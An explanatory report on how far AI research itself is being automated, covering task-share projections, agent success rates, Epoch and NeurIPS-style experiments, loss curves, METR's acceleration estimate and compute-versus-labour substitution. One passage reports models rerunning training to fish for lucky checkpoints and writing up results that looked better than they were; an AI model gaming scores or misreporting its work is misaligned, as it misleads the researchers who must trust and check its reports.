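| Date | Human share if machines take over a constant share of what remains | If they take over the same number of tasks every six months | If they can only ever do 40 percent of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 99 percent | 99 percent | 99 percent |
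| August 2026 | 74 percent | 74 percent | 74 percent |
| February 2027 | 55 percent | 49 percent | 65 percent |
| August 2027 | 41 percent | 24 percent | 62 percent |
| February 2028 | 31 percent | 0 percent | 61 percent |

These paths lead to steady exponential growth in effort, to full automation within two years, and to a one-time gain. Anthropic intends to publish the index regularly, so another year of readings should rule out some of the paths if the list of tasks and the grading stay the same.

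### The work that agents still do badly

How m changes depends on which tasks are left. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports agents' success rates on real work inside the company. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for four- to eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. As Infobae notes, OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise may not be due entirely to better models.

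A success rate of 46 percent overstates the share of such tasks that machines have taken over, because the researcher still has to find out which attempts failed, and for some work that takes nearly as long as doing it. Benchmarks may also overstate what the agents can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task AI can reliably complete inside OpenAI has grown much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted, because real work is messier than tasks that a computer can grade.

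Deciding what to try seems to be the hardest part of research to hand over to AI. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the company's pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them said that the main idea came from a person but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas. These are recollections by people judging their own contribution, but they suggest that invention in the field is not yet automated.

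Epoch AI directly tested whether Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Neither model had seen the paper describing that technique. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

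Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique slowed training, and the figure was 15 percent when training time was held equal. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable's technique didn't help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The write-ups made the results look better than they were, so a person would have to check everything.

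Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper scored higher but still did not match it. This result is perhaps more telling, because it suggests that agents have trouble both finding good ideas and carrying them out. But this was only one task, and Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, asked for a whole paper. They took the central questions of two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave them to agents, and had the original authors grade the results as conference reviewers would. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, a $3,000 budget for using the model, additional credits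 for AI chips and open access to the web. (A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra served as a check.)

The agents read the literature, set up their computers, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers without help. Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents chose poor hypotheses and kept going after a line of work had failed. On one paper, none of the ten rounds of self-review recommended acceptance, but the agent didn't change course. More computing would not have helped, since neither agent used even half its budget and one stopped seven hours early.

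Two papers are a tiny sample, and a grader who has spent months on a question may be hard on a different approach. Still, in both experiments, agents could do the engineering but lacked judgment about which results matter. In the model, this kind of judgment is the weak link, and it becomes more important as other tasks are automated.

Choosing research questions may not remain a human task for long. The Next Web describes an internal test at Anthropic that compared Claude's choice of next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Choosing a next step is a narrower task than choosing a research question, but a project consists largely of such steps.

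### Faster progress and its possible causes

If automation has raised research effort, AI should be improving faster. The clearest sign of faster improvement is in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It tracks how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Prediction is measured by the loss, which falls as predictions improve. On OpenAI's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's loss is equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely options for each next piece of code, and a loss of 0.76 is equivalent to choosing among 2.1.

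The plot of these losses shows a steep acceleration in 2026. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. The company says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

There are other explanations too. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's progress came mainly from later stages of training and from step-by-step reasoning. Any return to pretraining looks dramatic compared with those years. After GPT-4, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some earlier progress. The test set is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, though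 Zvi doubts this.

The model needs a measure of A, the stock of ideas, and there is no known way to convert loss into A. If loss falls twice as fast, ideas are not necessarily growing twice as fast. Nobody knows how low loss can go, and near that minimum a small improvement may take much more effort, and be worth much more, than a large one earlier.

METR investigated Anthropic with access to internal data. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most for the value of sigma.

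This is the best evidence so far that automation has raised research output as well as agents' activity. It doesn't confirm the earlier illustration. A 79 percent increase in effort falls inside METR's range, but so would almost any moderate increase, and Anthropic's computing power was presumably growing as well.

According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI estimates that the whole field has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only about 17 percent higher, even though the use of agents grew very quickly during this period. The comparison is loose because the two figures cover different periods and models, but it gives reason not to treat growth in agent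 workdays as growth in research effort.

### Can computing replace researchers?

AI research uses computing both to run agents that do researchers' work and to run experiments. If experiments are essential and computing for them is limited, even a perfect substitute for researchers could speed up research only to a limited extent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) lists computing among the constraints that could become more important as others ease. It also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, which the company links both to heavier use of Codex and to an increase in available computing. Because Codex use and computing rose together, the record doesn't show which had been limiting experiments.

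Direct estimates of sigma between computing and researchers are scarce, and the attempt that Cunningham and colleagues cite was inconclusive. However, there are several guesses about a related number, the factor by which researchers would have to speed up to double the pace of AI progress with computing unchanged. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about five, and Redwood Research takes a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project to imply about eight. Anthropic had suggested a factor roughly ten times the productivity gain it was observing, which would be around 40 if that gain was fourfold. Redwood Research considers this far too high.

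All of these guesses imply that increasing labor alone has little effect. Each is consistent with very different values of sigma, so they do not determine it. The table assumes that each guess is right about doubling and shows what would happen if researchers became a thousand times as fast.

| Speedup of researchers needed to double progress | Progress with researchers 1,000 times as fast, if sigma = 1 | The same, if sigma = 0.5 |
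|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 20 times | 2.7 times |
| 8 times | 10 times | 2.3 times |
| 40 times | 3.7 times | 2.1 times |

With sigma at 0.5, progress in the last column is already near its ceiling, and only more computing or better use of it would help. The guesses give fairly similar results for the next doubling, but results beyond that depend almost entirely on sigma.

In a survey of OpenAI's staff, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing. If those losses are equally bad and sigma is 1, computing has an exponent about 1.4 times that of people, or 0.59 against 0.41 if the two add up to 1. An exponent of 0.41 is close to the 0.43 implied by Redwood Research's guess of five times. The same answers would imply that the agents are worth only a 23 percent increase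 in progress. This is a lot to infer from a hypothetical question, and colleagues may seem more expendable when one has agents to replace them. Still, the answers suggest that staff regard computing as the scarcer input.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a more direct comparison by METR. Volunteers in a public contest compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024. METR estimated that each further 1 percent improvement takes people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each on the same problem. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved the time by about 1 and 1.5 percent respectively. AI made progress more cheaply than people only up to a certain budget, which was at most $3,300.

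Here additional spending on machines quickly lost its effect, as expected if agents could do some but not all of the necessary tasks. A more capable model would move the crossing point outward, so the result is better evidence about those agents than about sigma. It also comes from a contest in which people had already found the easy improvements.

### Why other research may not follow

AI research is unusually well suited to automation. Nearly all of it happens on computers, many results have a score that a machine can check, and the researchers also build the tools. Software research also seems to have much higher returns than research in the economy as a whole.

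The automation rate for research overall eventually falls to that of the slowest field, however large the faster fields are. Suppose AI research makes up 5 percent of all research tasks and is automated at 58 percent a year, while the other 95 percent is automated at 1.7 percent. The combined theta starts at 4.5 percent and falls to 1.9 percent after five years and 1.7 percent after ten, because by then almost none of the remaining human tasks are in AI research.

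This calculation leaves out the effect of better AI models on other fields. These models can take over tasks there, so progress in AI research could raise those fields' automation rates instead of only being averaged with them. Mathematics is the best example. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began once it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. But mathematics, like AI research, doesn't require physical experiments. Most of science does, and those experiments take time even when a model can identify the right ones to run. We can't tell from an AI company's figures how much of that time robots and simulations could save.
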